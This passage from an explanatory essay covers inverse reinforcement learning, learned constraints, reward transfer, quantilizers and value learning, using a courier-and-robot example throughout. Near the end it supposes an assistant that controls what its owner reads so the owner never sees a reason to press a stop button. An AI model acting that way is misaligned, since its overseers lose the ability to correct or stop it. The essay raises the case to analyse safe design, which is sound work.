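| A rule about that lawn only | Yes | The one with the penalty |
| Dislike of mud | Yes, unless the courier minds mud more than 10 units of walking | Depends on how much the courier minds |
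| A cart | Yes, if the robot has no cart | The one with the penalty |
| A hidden gap, or habit | Yes | The one with the penalty |

The robot with the penalty is right in more of these cases, but its mistake in the first row is to break a rule.

The first depot couldn't have settled the matter, because crossing saved only 2 there. If the courier never errs, going round at that depot shows only that *w* is at least 2. If the same courier goes round at the second depot, *w* must be at least 10. In general, *w* is at least as large as the largest saving the courier has declined. No number of refusals can prove there is a ban, because the courier might still accept a larger saving. But a single crossing at the second depot would show that *w* is at most 10 and that there is no ban.

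A Boltzmann-rational courier with α = 1 goes round the second lawn with probability 1/(1 + exp(10 − *w*)). This probability is 0.0009 at *w* = 3, 0.5 at *w* = 10 and 1 under a ban. Going round once is therefore about 1,100 times as likely under a ban as at *w* = 3, but only twice as likely as at *w* = 10.

Suppose someone has collapsed on the far side of the second lawn and the robot is carrying a first-aid kit. It ought to cross, even if a rule forbids crossing on ordinary days, but neither robot has learned anything about emergencies from watching deliveries. The robot with the ban does the wrong thing and stays off the lawn. The robot with the penalty crosses, but only because crossing saves more than 3 units. If it saved 2, the robot would take the kit the long way round, as it would a parcel.

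An observer who maps permissible regions can at least represent this ignorance. The region *A*(*x*) depends on the situation *x*, and no demonstration covers a situation where someone has collapsed. The robot then needs guidance from another source, such as a person it can call.

### When a learned reward survives new streets

A reward can explain the old behaviour perfectly and still fail when the environment changes. Adding 5 for arriving at the church on the route of length 6, and subtracting 5 for leaving it, made no difference to any route's total. Suppose a learned reward attaches these amounts to streets, adding 5 for taking Church Street and subtracting 5 for taking the street out of the church. The council then diverts Church Street away from the church, and the route that starts with it now has length 11. The robot still gains 5 for taking Church Street but no longer loses 5 for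 leaving the church. It scores this route at −6, prefers it to the route of length 7, and walks 4 units further than necessary.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify this problem and propose learning a reward that depends only on the state, not the action. They prove that such a reward works under any transition probabilities if it produces the optimal policy in the original environment, the true reward also depends only on the state, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

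The proof starts from the fact that the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a shaping term,

γ E[f(s′)] − f(s),

where f is some number for each state and E averages over the next state s′. Neither reward depends on the action, so this term can't depend on it either. All the states that can follow a given state must therefore have the same f. If all the states are linked, f must be the same everywhere. The two rewards then differ by a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour as long as the agent can't change how long the task lasts. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that only a state-only reward can work under all transition probabilities.

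Their algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from a policy's steps, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. The classifier scores a step from s to s′ using

g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the learned reward, and h absorbs any shaping. After training, the designer keeps g and discards h.

In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled on the hind legs, and it averaged 130.3 over five runs. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −58.8, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. Training on the learned reward therefore worked far better than copying the policy, but it produced less than half the score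 of training on the true reward.

Ignoring actions can also lower performance in the original environment. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't. Designers get a reward that transfers to new environments by assuming that actions don't matter in themselves, which may be false if the demonstrator minds effort.

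*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a different condition on the environment. With a discount factor close to 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics when P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. This means that if each state is assigned a number, that number can stay the same on average from each step to the next only if it is the same for every state. The condition alone doesn't help when the true reward depends on actions.

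### Watching the same demonstrator in several places

Watching demonstrators with the same reward in different environments can also remove the ambiguity. For example, a reward that includes an extra 5 for Church Street fits the courier's behaviour before the diversion, but it doesn't fit a courier who then switches to the route of length 7.

Two environments can be enough to recover a reward that carries over to new ones if the observer knows the complete policy of an entropy-regularised demonstrator in each. This requires that the only shaping that leaves both policies unchanged is adding a constant to every reward. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition isn't enough when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

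The counterexample has two actions and two states, one good and one bad. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75 per cent of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25 per cent of the time, except that one of the actions makes staying in the bad state very slightly more likely. Someone who wanted to be in the bad state would behave almost exactly like the demonstrators, because the choice of action makes so little difference. The opposite of the true reward therefore fits both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can control where it goes, a machine with this reward does badly.

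Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how different two sets of transition probabilities are. They prove that a reward learned in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any environment, within a margin of error. A reward learned from one demonstrator in one environment transfers to environments that differ only slightly from that one.

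The direction of transfer can matter too. Larian and colleagues describe two grids with the same two features but different layouts. Demonstrations and other feedback in the first grid are enough to learn a reward that works in both, but feedback in the second leaves the reward ambiguous in a way that can cause failures in the first.

When demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) has the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. Suppose the courier has α = 1 and can either cross a lawn or take the only way round it. If *p* is the probability of crossing, each morning provides *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about *w*. When *w* is 10, a site where crossing saves 10 provides 0.25 units, and a site where it saves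 2 provides about 0.0003. The observer would need about 750 mornings at the second site to learn as much as from one morning at the first.

The machine can't pick the best environment at the start, because the best choice depends on the *w* it is trying to learn. Villin and colleagues therefore have it visit every available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of *w*. It then picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where its estimate is still uncertain. They prove that the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of rounds of demonstrations, and that this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

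These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how consistently the demonstrator chooses. If the demonstrator deviates from that model, Villin and colleagues add an error term proportional to how far the behaviour falls short of optimal. The courier must also have the same reward at every site, so one who obeys a local rule at one site would mislead the machine.

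Transfer also requires data about the states that matter in the new environment. A robot that has watched couriers only on quiet streets may have to use a busy one after a road closure. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pooling demonstrations from agents with different rewards in the same environment, assuming that each reward is a mixture of a few shared components. Each courier then needn't have used every street, as long as other couriers have. The method had lower losses in new environments than the alternatives it was tested against, but it can't help with a street that nobody has used.

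### Moving a constraint to another robot

A rule against walking on a lawn may apply to every robot, whatever its task or number of legs. Anwar and colleagues tested whether their neural-network constraints would transfer between tasks and robots in this way. They used the ban on going more than 3 units back, which their method had learned from 45 recordings, each 500 steps long, of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

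They then gave the learned constraint to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a much simpler Point robot. The Point robot earned reward for circling its starting point at a distance of 10 units, so the rule blocked part of its circle. Averaged over five runs, both robots performed about as well as a demonstrator that obeyed the rule. Constraints from two other methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less than one that ignored the rule, even though that robot lost much of its reward because breaking the rule ended an episode.

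Anwar and colleagues needed to retrain the constraint using only Ant's position before transferring it to the Point robot, because most of Ant's state means nothing for a robot without legs. This was sensible, but it meant they had specified which part of the state the rule was about.

A learned constraint can also contain part of the demonstrator's task. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate the two without knowing the task reward in advance. Their method first infers one overall reward from the demonstrations. It then searches a family of task rewards, chosen by the designer, for the one that accounts for the most of the demonstrator's behaviour. It treats whatever remains as a soft constraint, which the designer can combine with a new task reward.

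Suppose the courier's overall reward is distance plus a lawn penalty. If the designer's family of task rewards depends only on distance, the lawn penalty is left over and becomes the constraint. If the family also includes lawn crossings, the task reward can account for the entire overall reward, leaving no constraint. As in CoCoRL's junction test, the result depends on the designer's choice of features.

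Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. They gave the method 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and defined the task by the positions of the tray and the goal, leaving out the tilt. Across 6,000 test settings, some with new objects, its success rate reached up to 89.1 per cent. Its largest lead over the next best method, Anwar and colleagues', was 72 per cent, with new objects. The other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with the task reward, which Jang and colleagues take as a sign that those methods had mixed the two.

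In the new task, the method allows any step whose learned cost is no higher than the highest cost in the demonstrations. A single careless step by the demonstrator could therefore raise the limit for every step.

### A constraint that depends on the demonstrator's brakes

Even a method that works perfectly may learn something other than the rule. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues distinguish states where failure has happened (the failure set) from states where it has become inevitable. A car that has hit a wall is in the failure set. A car 10 metres from the wall at motorway speed isn't there yet, but it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. Together, these two kinds of state make up what control engineers call the backward reachable tube.

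The central lemma is that a demonstrator who avoids the failure set has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube.

1. A policy that avoids failure can't enter the tube, because every path from inside the tube leads to failure.
2. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure, because the failure set is part of the tube.

Both cases therefore allow the same policies, so the best allowed policies are also the same. An observer watching safe drivers can't tell whether they are avoiding the wall or avoiding every position from which they would hit it.

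Qadri and colleagues then show that, of the two sets, an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game finds the tube. They give both the demonstrator and the learner a bonus for entropy. Before it has any constraints, the learner visits every state some of the time. The demonstrator visits every state outside the tube some of the time and never enters the tube. A perfect classifier compares how often the two visit each state, so its score is infinite inside the tube and finite outside it. Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state, but pooling demonstrations from many tasks makes this assumption more realistic.

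For example, suppose two cars drive straight towards a wall with no room to steer. One has good brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, and the other has poor brakes that slow it by 4. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, the car with good brakes needs 25 metres and the car with poor brakes needs 50.

If the car with good brakes learns its constraint from the car with poor brakes, it will treat travelling at 20 metres per second 40 metres from the wall as unsafe, although it could stop with 15 metres to spare. At 25 metres from the wall, the learned constraint limits it to about 14 metres per second, while its own brakes would allow 20. The constraint is safe but too strict, and on some tasks it could leave the car no permitted way to reach its goal.

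In the reverse case, the car with poor brakes learns that 30 metres is a safe distance at 20 metres per second. If it only checks whether its current state is in the learned set, it will start braking 25 metres from the wall and hit it at about 14.1 metres per second. It can avoid the crash by planning ahead with a correct model of its own brakes. Even its hardest braking from 30 metres would bring it into the learned set after another 10 metres, so it has to slow down earlier.

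Qadri and colleagues say that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle will also be too strict for a less agile one. That doesn't follow if the more agile vehicle can do everything the less agile one can. If the less agile vehicle can follow a path that keeps it safe for ever, the more agile vehicle could also stay safe from every state on that path, so the path never enters the more agile vehicle's tube. The less agile vehicle therefore loses no safe options if it plans ahead to avoid that tube. In the braking example, it has to keep exactly the 50 metres that its own brakes require.

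Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version of the car could turn and change speed quickly, with controls ranging from −1.5 to 1.5. The other was less agile, with controls ranging from −0.7 to 0.7. They learned a constraint for each version from demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals, and also calculated the tubes directly from the obstacle's position and the car's dynamics. The learned constraints resembled the calculated tubes, and the less agile car had the larger tube. The remaining errors came partly from places the demonstrations didn't cover. Their argument about transfer is mathematical, and they didn't train one car on the other's constraint.

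When a vehicle can stop or turn almost at once, the tube is barely larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues think this is why methods seemed to recover the true constraint in earlier experiments with agile robots. It may also have helped the constraint that Anwar and colleagues learned from Ant transfer to the Point robot.

One proposal is to recover the failure set by learning constraints from vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. With the two cars, this gives the tube of the car with good brakes, which still includes being 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. The overlap shrinks to little more than the wall itself only if one of the demonstrators can stop almost instantly.

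### What strong optimisation does to small errors

The harder a machine searches for the best option, the more the errors in its learned reward matter. Suppose a robot's map has 10 routes, each with a true reward of −6, and the robot's estimates of those rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high. With 1,000 routes, it will be about 3.2 too high.

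That example is harmless because all the routes are equally good. But suppose there is also a route of length 3 through a building site, and the learned reward covers only distance and lawn crossings. A robot with a poor map may never find this route, but one with a complete map will take it every day, because the reward doesn't penalize crossing a building site.

A robot that uses only the courier's routes won't go through the building site, but it also can't take a new shortcut, and neither can a robot kept inside CoCoRL's hull. The designer can estimate a limit on this loss, because the robot does no worse than the best route in its region.

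A region that is slightly too wide can be much worse. Suppose a robot's region contains 1,000 routes, and only the one through the building site is unacceptable. If the robot picks at random, it will take that route once in 1,000 deliveries on average. If it picks the shortest route, and that is the one through the building site, it will take it every time. Unacceptable routes are often short, because there is little need to forbid a long detour that nobody wants to take. The safety of a permissible region therefore depends on both its limits and how the machine chooses within them.

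### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a middle course between copying the demonstrator and maximising a reward. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she was concerned that maximisers can find unintended solutions when their utility function leaves out something the operators care about. For example, a system might make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

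A quantilizer starts with a base distribution *D*, which here gives the probability that the demonstrator would choose each act. It ranks the acts by a learned reward and keeps the top-ranked acts whose combined probability is *q*. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to *D*. At *q* = 1 it imitates the demonstrator. As *q* approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring act that the demonstrator might choose.

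If *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer chooses from the top tenth. The acts it keeps had a total probability of 0.1 and now have a total of 1, so the probability of each one rises by a factor of 10. The other acts have probability 0, apart from one on the boundary, which may be kept in part. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing act *a*, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every act a.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that act *a* does. The harm may be unknown, but it must never be negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all acts gives

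Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the demonstrator's. Choosing from the top tenth therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, however bad the learned reward is.

For example, the courier forgot the rule and crossed the lawn on one morning out of 300. A robot that picks at random from the 30 shortest recorded walks will cross the lawn on one morning in 30. A robot that always picks the shortest will cross it every day.

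A simpler method has a similar guarantee. The robot can draw 10 walks at random from the courier's distribution and take the best. The harm from the chosen walk can't be more than the total harm from all 10, so its expected harm is at most 10 times the courier's.

In the LessWrong discussion *explained simply quantilizers*, one contributor considers another of Taylor's theorems to be the important part of her work. By this theorem, if all we know about the true cost is that the base policy's expected cost is below some limit, no other way of choosing does better than a quantilizer. But a designer who knows that the lawn is the only danger can do better by forbidding the lawn.

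The bound is useful only if the demonstrator rarely does harm. If a courier crosses the lawn on one morning in ten, the shortest tenth of the routes are all lawn crossings, so the quantilizer will cross every morning. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the main requirement as a base distribution that we can sample many times without getting a bad result, and notes that one is hard to find.

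A quantilizer, like a robot kept in a narrow region, also can't do better than the demonstrator's best behavior. Suppose the courier obeys the ban and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, so the average walk is 6.36 units. Choosing from the top tenth of the courier's walks reduces the average to 6, because the robot no longer copies the longer ones. But it will never take a new path of length 5 that the courier doesn't use.

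The guarantee can weaken over repeated choices because, as *explained simply quantilizers* warns, correlations between separate episodes can multiply the harm. Suppose grass survives occasional crossings but dies if someone crosses on three mornings in a row, and the courier crosses on 1 per cent of mornings at random. The chance of crossings on three given mornings is one in a million. A robot that chooses from the top tenth each morning can cross on 10 per cent of mornings, which raises that chance to one in a thousand, so the expected harm grows by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10. Choosing from the top tenth of complete three-morning plans would restore the original bound, but the robot would then need a reliable model of how the courier behaves over three mornings. For damage that takes a year to build up, the model would have to cover the whole year.

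## What each reading can teach a machine about human values

Some researchers hope that machines can learn from people's behaviour what those people value in general, including how they weigh health, money, friendship and fairness to strangers. This is called value learning. It would be most useful for machines whose decisions have effects that nobody can list in advance.

### The argument from rewards

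The case for value learning by IRL has four premises.

1. A reward function can represent what people value.
2. Behaviour reveals that reward to an observer with a good model of human error.
3. Whatever the behaviour leaves ambiguous is harmless.
4. Maximising the inferred reward has good results.

Stuart Russell, who helped to found IRL, proposes in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. In his proposal, the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as the main evidence about them.

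The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it asks first and the owner always answers correctly, the expected value is 6, because the owner stops the plan if it is bad.

That benefit depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than 2 when *e* is above 0.4. So even a robot built to defer to people needs a good model of their mistakes.

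### Values that don't fit one reward

Suppose a courier is choosing between a job near an elderly parent and a better-paid job abroad, and can't say that either is better. The employer abroad then offers another £10 a month, and the courier still can't say which is better. If a reward gave the two original jobs equal scores, it would have to score the improved offer above the job near the parent, so no single reward can represent the courier's attitude.

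Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two co-authors discuss such incommensurable values in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper that argues against treating preferences as the target for AI systems. One way to handle them is to give the machine several rewards and let it rank one option above another only when all the rewards agree. It can then choose any option that no other option beats. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, cite the economist Amartya Sen's point that choosing this way is often rational. For example, a donkey between two piles of hay doesn't need to rank them to know that eating either is better than starving.

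The set of unbeaten options looks a lot like a permissible region, so this reply saves reward learning by giving up the idea that there is always a best act.

### Telling mistakes from values

Suppose the courier sometimes takes a wrong turning and doubles back, and sometimes stops to chat with a neighbour. Both habits make deliveries later, and an accurate model of the courier predicts both. A robot meant to do better than the courier should drop the wrong turning, but perhaps not the chat. The robot can't learn which of the two is a mistake just from a more accurate model.

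In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers this the central difficulty. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thinks even this version of the problem is wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann's result helps explain why, since many combinations of wants and errors would produce the same table.

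Christiano thinks a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's errors to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. He doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect cognitive science to find a convenient hidden objective. If the brain is optimising anything, he thinks it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't what most people want a machine to pursue for them.

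Christiano also complains that existing error models are very simple, often just random noise with a bias towards better actions. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) offers a richer model of a person who plans a little, acts, and then plans again. This lets an observer infer a goal from a failed attempt. For example, a courier who walks into a dead end may still be heading for the door.

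This is an improvement for tasks with recognisable goals, but the designer still has to decide that limited planning is the mistake and that the goal is what the person values. Christiano accepts that simple error models can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

### Questions that people haven't settled

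Earlier we saw that an ambiguous reward is harmless while a machine stays on the courier's streets, but can cause trouble elsewhere. This problem is worse for values in general. Suppose two rewards explain everything people have done so far, but one gives much more weight to people who haven't been born yet. A machine that helps set climate policy could reach very different conclusions depending on which reward it used.

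Russell's machine would detect the disagreement and ask, but people may not have a stable answer. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, notes that people often give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. He thinks that in many such cases there is probably no unified fact about what the person wants. If the robot's owner answers at random, *e* is 0.5 and asking is worth 1, while going ahead is worth 2.

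A reader of Christiano's essay suggests that when preferences are unclear, a machine should protect people's ability to decide for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. This rule about how to treat people seems sensible, but it doesn't follow from the inferred reward, so the machine's designers would have to choose it.

The last premise, that maximising the inferred reward has good results, is doubtful even when the reward is nearly right, because strong optimisation can exploit small errors. Even a reward that captures someone's preferences perfectly may include a desire for others to suffer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors point out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A defender of IRL can reply that the machine should weigh everyone's preferences, including the victims'.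 But then someone has to decide how to compare those preferences, and observing people's behaviour doesn't settle how to do that.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

All these objections are strongest against a machine that tries to learn a person's values completely. Arbital's essay calls this ambitious value learning. The machine learns what the person wants over the very long term, and could keep pursuing it after the person's death. Its plans for the coming months may be quite different from those the person would have chosen.

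In narrow value learning, the machine tries to learn the smaller goals a person is already pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug in a program without introducing another. It may correct what the person would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't try to replace their short-term goals with better ones.

The obvious drawback of narrow learning is that machines could eventually make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use them. Christiano replies that narrow learning may achieve more than it seems to, for three reasons. People have some clear goals that are useful for almost anything else, such as understanding the world better and staying in control of their machines, and a machine could use its full abilities to pursue these. It could also help people work out what they want by correcting errors in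 their deliberation. And people with good assistants could form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves, while the assistants only help with the next step at each point.

The argument about control is the most important and the most demanding. Suppose an assistant acquires money and computers on its owner's behalf, and learns that "control" means the owner can press a stop button. If it also decides everything the owner gets to read, the owner may never see a reason to press the button. Christiano acknowledges that the machine would need a robust idea of meaningful control, but points out that it could keep asking its users as circumstances change and wouldn't have to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict.

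Narrow value learning still infers what people want, but the machine also must not pursue short-term goals wildly different from its user's. That limit makes it similar to the permissible-region reading.

### The argument from permissible regions

The corresponding case for learning limits also has four premises.

1. The conduct we observed was acceptable.
2. The limits we infer from it extend to new cases.
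3. A machine that stays within those limits behaves well enough.
4. The machine's goal comes from somewhere else.

This argument avoids most of the difficulties with rewards, but it needs the demonstrators' conduct to be acceptable as it stands.

A permissible region also gives the machine nothing to aim for. If the region includes staying at the depot, a delivery robot can satisfy every limit by never leaving, because it won't cross any lawns, bump into anyone or break a speed limit. This is harmless when the robot has nothing to deliver. The premise that the goal comes from elsewhere is meant to cover the cases when it does. Once someone tells the robot to deliver a parcel, it has to leave the depot and will choose among the acceptable ways to make the delivery.

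Giving the robot a task doesn't help when inaction is wrong for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a robot delivering a parcel passes someone who has collapsed. Walking on is normally acceptable and gets the parcel there sooner, but now the robot ought to stop or call for help.

A permissible region can express this duty. If *x* is the situation in which someone has collapsed, *A*(*x*) can include stopping and calling for help but not walking on. Gaus and Nichols similarly treat a requirement to do something as a prohibition on failing to do it.

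Learning the duty is harder. Suppose an observer has watched 20 couriers in this situation, and all of them stopped. If walking on were acceptable and couriers did so half the time, the chance that all 20 would stop would be about one in a million. That is good evidence of a duty, but it depends on an assumption about how couriers choose. An observer who knows only that the couriers acted acceptably can't conclude that they had to stop. And if a 21st courier walks on, this observer has to conclude that walking on is acceptable too.

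IRL does better here if it infers that people care about the health of strangers. A robot with that reward has a reason to help in situations that no demonstrator has faced. But it may also have a reason to abandon its parcels and spend the day looking for people to help, which few of the demonstrators would have done.

### When ordinary conduct is unjust

Suppose a machine learns to run a shop in a town where 9 out of 10 shopkeepers refuse to serve members of a minority and the tenth serves everybody. An observer who assumes that the shopkeepers all have the same reward function and are Boltzmann-rational with a parameter of 1 will infer that the reward for refusing is about 2.2 higher than the reward for serving, and a machine that maximises this inferred reward will refuse every time.

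On the permissible-region reading, both refusing and serving are acceptable. This is also wrong, but it at least leaves the machine free to serve everyone. The machine will do so if the owner wants to sell as much as possible, but it may refuse if the owner wants to please the majority.

If all the shopkeepers refuse, a machine that keeps to demonstrated conduct can't serve the minority. It treats the just act as unacceptable because nobody has done it. IRL might do better, but only if the observer knows enough about why the shopkeepers refuse. If they would rather sell to everyone but are afraid of losing other customers, a machine with their reward would serve everyone in a town where that danger didn't exist. But if they refuse because they dislike the minority, the reward it learns will include that dislike.

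Collecting more examples of the same conduct won't fix the problem, because somebody has to judge the conduct. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about experiments on moral learning, suggests judging it by asking what a rule is for. A law that lets men vote but not women doesn't fit any reasonable account of what voting rights are for, so we have grounds for changing it even if everyone follows it. A learner that only learns the rules it is taught can't improve them this way.

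### Acts that no person could perform

A courier may walk down any street at any hour. If a company sent 10,000 robots down the same street at once, each robot would be doing something a courier may do, but the residents wouldn't be able to leave their houses.

Demonstrations contain no evidence about whether a fleet of robots on the street is acceptable, because no demonstrator has ever deployed one or had the chance to refrain. If the features describe one robot at a time, CoCoRL will certify each robot's walk and fail to detect the problem with the fleet. If they include the number of robots on the street, CoCoRL will exclude the fleet, but it will also exclude two robots if no two couriers have ever used the street together.

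A learned reward gives a score even to acts that people can't do, but the score may be unreliable. If the reward covers only distance and lawn crossings, the machine will treat 10,000 walks as 10,000 times as bad as one, because the reward leaves out crowding. Forbidding all such acts would prevent a lot of harm, but it would also rule out many useful things that only machines can do, such as testing a million possible medicines overnight.

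Gaus and Nichols note that someone choosing between two things they like can simply pick one, but someone trying to follow rules can't simply pick when the rules don't settle whether an act is allowed. A machine that relies on limits therefore needs a default for acts that no demonstration covers.

### How people learn rules from examples

People also have to apply a few rules to cases that the rules don't mention. In principle they could default to natural liberty, where anything that no rule forbids is permitted, or to residual prohibition, where anything that no rule permits is forbidden.

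Gaus and Nichols found that whether people treat an unmentioned act as permitted depends on the kind of rules they have learned. In their first study, with 114 people recruited online, those who had learned prohibitions tended to treat the act as permitted, while the answers of those who had learned permissions were no different from chance. A second study with 49 people had the same result. In another experiment, with 93 people, some learned both kinds of rule. Their answers differed strongly from those of people taught permissions and only slightly from those of people taught prohibitions, which suggests that natural liberty (treating whatever isn't prohibited as permitted) has some advantage as a default.

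*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) used a story about a farm with four barns. Adults, 40 in each group, learned two rules about whether mice may, must not or must visit the red barn and the yellow barn. They then rated how permissible, forbidden or obligatory it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
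|---|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

After learning permissions, these adults applied residual prohibition much more firmly than Gaus and Nichols's first participants did. None of the three groups thought Marky had to visit the green barn. After learning duties, the adults leaned towards thinking he was allowed to, although their average permissibility rating wasn't significantly above the scale's midpoint.

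Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged 4 to 6, fewer than the 120 they had planned. Of those who learned prohibitions, 25 out of 35 said it was okay for Marky to go into the green barn. Of those who learned permissions, 23 out of 34 said it wasn't okay, a result just short of statistical significance. The children who learned duties differed most from the adults, with 23 out of 33 saying it wasn't okay. Like the adults, the children showed no sign of inferring new duties.

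Both defaults make sense if the learner assumes that the teacher has chosen the rules helpfully. Suppose the teacher picks two true permissions at random, and the learner starts out considering every set of permitted barns equally likely. If only the red and yellow barns are permitted, the teacher has to name those two. If one other barn is also permitted, the probability of naming those two is 1/3, and if all four are permitted it is 1/6. After hearing those two named, the learner should give the green barn a 27 per cent chance of being permitted. If the teacher instead picks two true prohibitions and names the red and yellow barns, the same calculation gives the green barn a 73 per cent chance of being permitted.

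The size principle applies here too, so examples of permitted acts favour a small permitted set and examples of forbidden acts favour a small forbidden set. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the principle to explain how people learn subtle moral distinctions, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it.

*Learning social rules* describes participants who learned a rule from examples of people breaking it. When the examples were of people causing a bad outcome, participants applied the rule to other ways of causing bad outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent them. They extended the rule to such failures only if the examples included some. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to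 infer the narrower rule.

Suppose there are five ways to cause a bad outcome and five ways to allow it. Under a rule against causing it, each of the five violations has probability 1/5. Under a rule that also covers allowing it, each of the ten violations has probability 1/10. One example of causing the outcome therefore favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1, which seems too weak to explain why a single example was enough. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also form a general expectation from the rules they already know, most of which concern acts. If that expectation favours the narrower rule by 9 to 1, a single example raises the odds to 18 to 1.

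A machine that generalises as people did in these experiments won't infer a duty to help from rules about what it may or mustn't do, or from examples of people causing harm, so someone will have to teach it that failing to help can be wrong.

The results don't settle which default a machine should use when it watches ordinary conduct. The participants learned from stated rules or labelled violations, and a courier going to work provides neither.

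Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty is the better default for an open society because it lets people explore new circumstances without first having to justify themselves. This is a good argument for people, whose experiments are usually small enough for others to object before they do much damage, but it is weaker for a fleet of 10,000 robots. In later experiments, reported in *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus found that people are less inclined to assume that an unmentioned act is permitted if it could do harm. A machine could similarly apply natural liberty to small, reversible acts and residual prohibition to dangerous ones, but it would need some other way of knowing which acts are dangerous.

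### Norms or preferences as the target

Some critics think value learning should aim at norms, the shared standards by which people judge each other's conduct, rather than at preferences. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz argued that IRL alone can't adequately represent ethical behaviour, because norms often depend on what happened earlier and on what would have happened otherwise. They recommended a hybrid system.

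For example, if the courier has promised to arrive by noon, arriving at one o'clock is wrong, but without the promise it is fine. A reward that depends only on the courier's present position and next step can't make this distinction, though a defender of IRL can reply that the designer should add the promise to the state. A written rule about promises still makes it easier to find out what went wrong, since a low total reward doesn't show whether the robot broke a promise or just walked too far.

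Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors object to making preferences the target, however the machine learns them. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good tutor, for instance, doesn't give a pupil all the answers, even if the pupil would prefer it.

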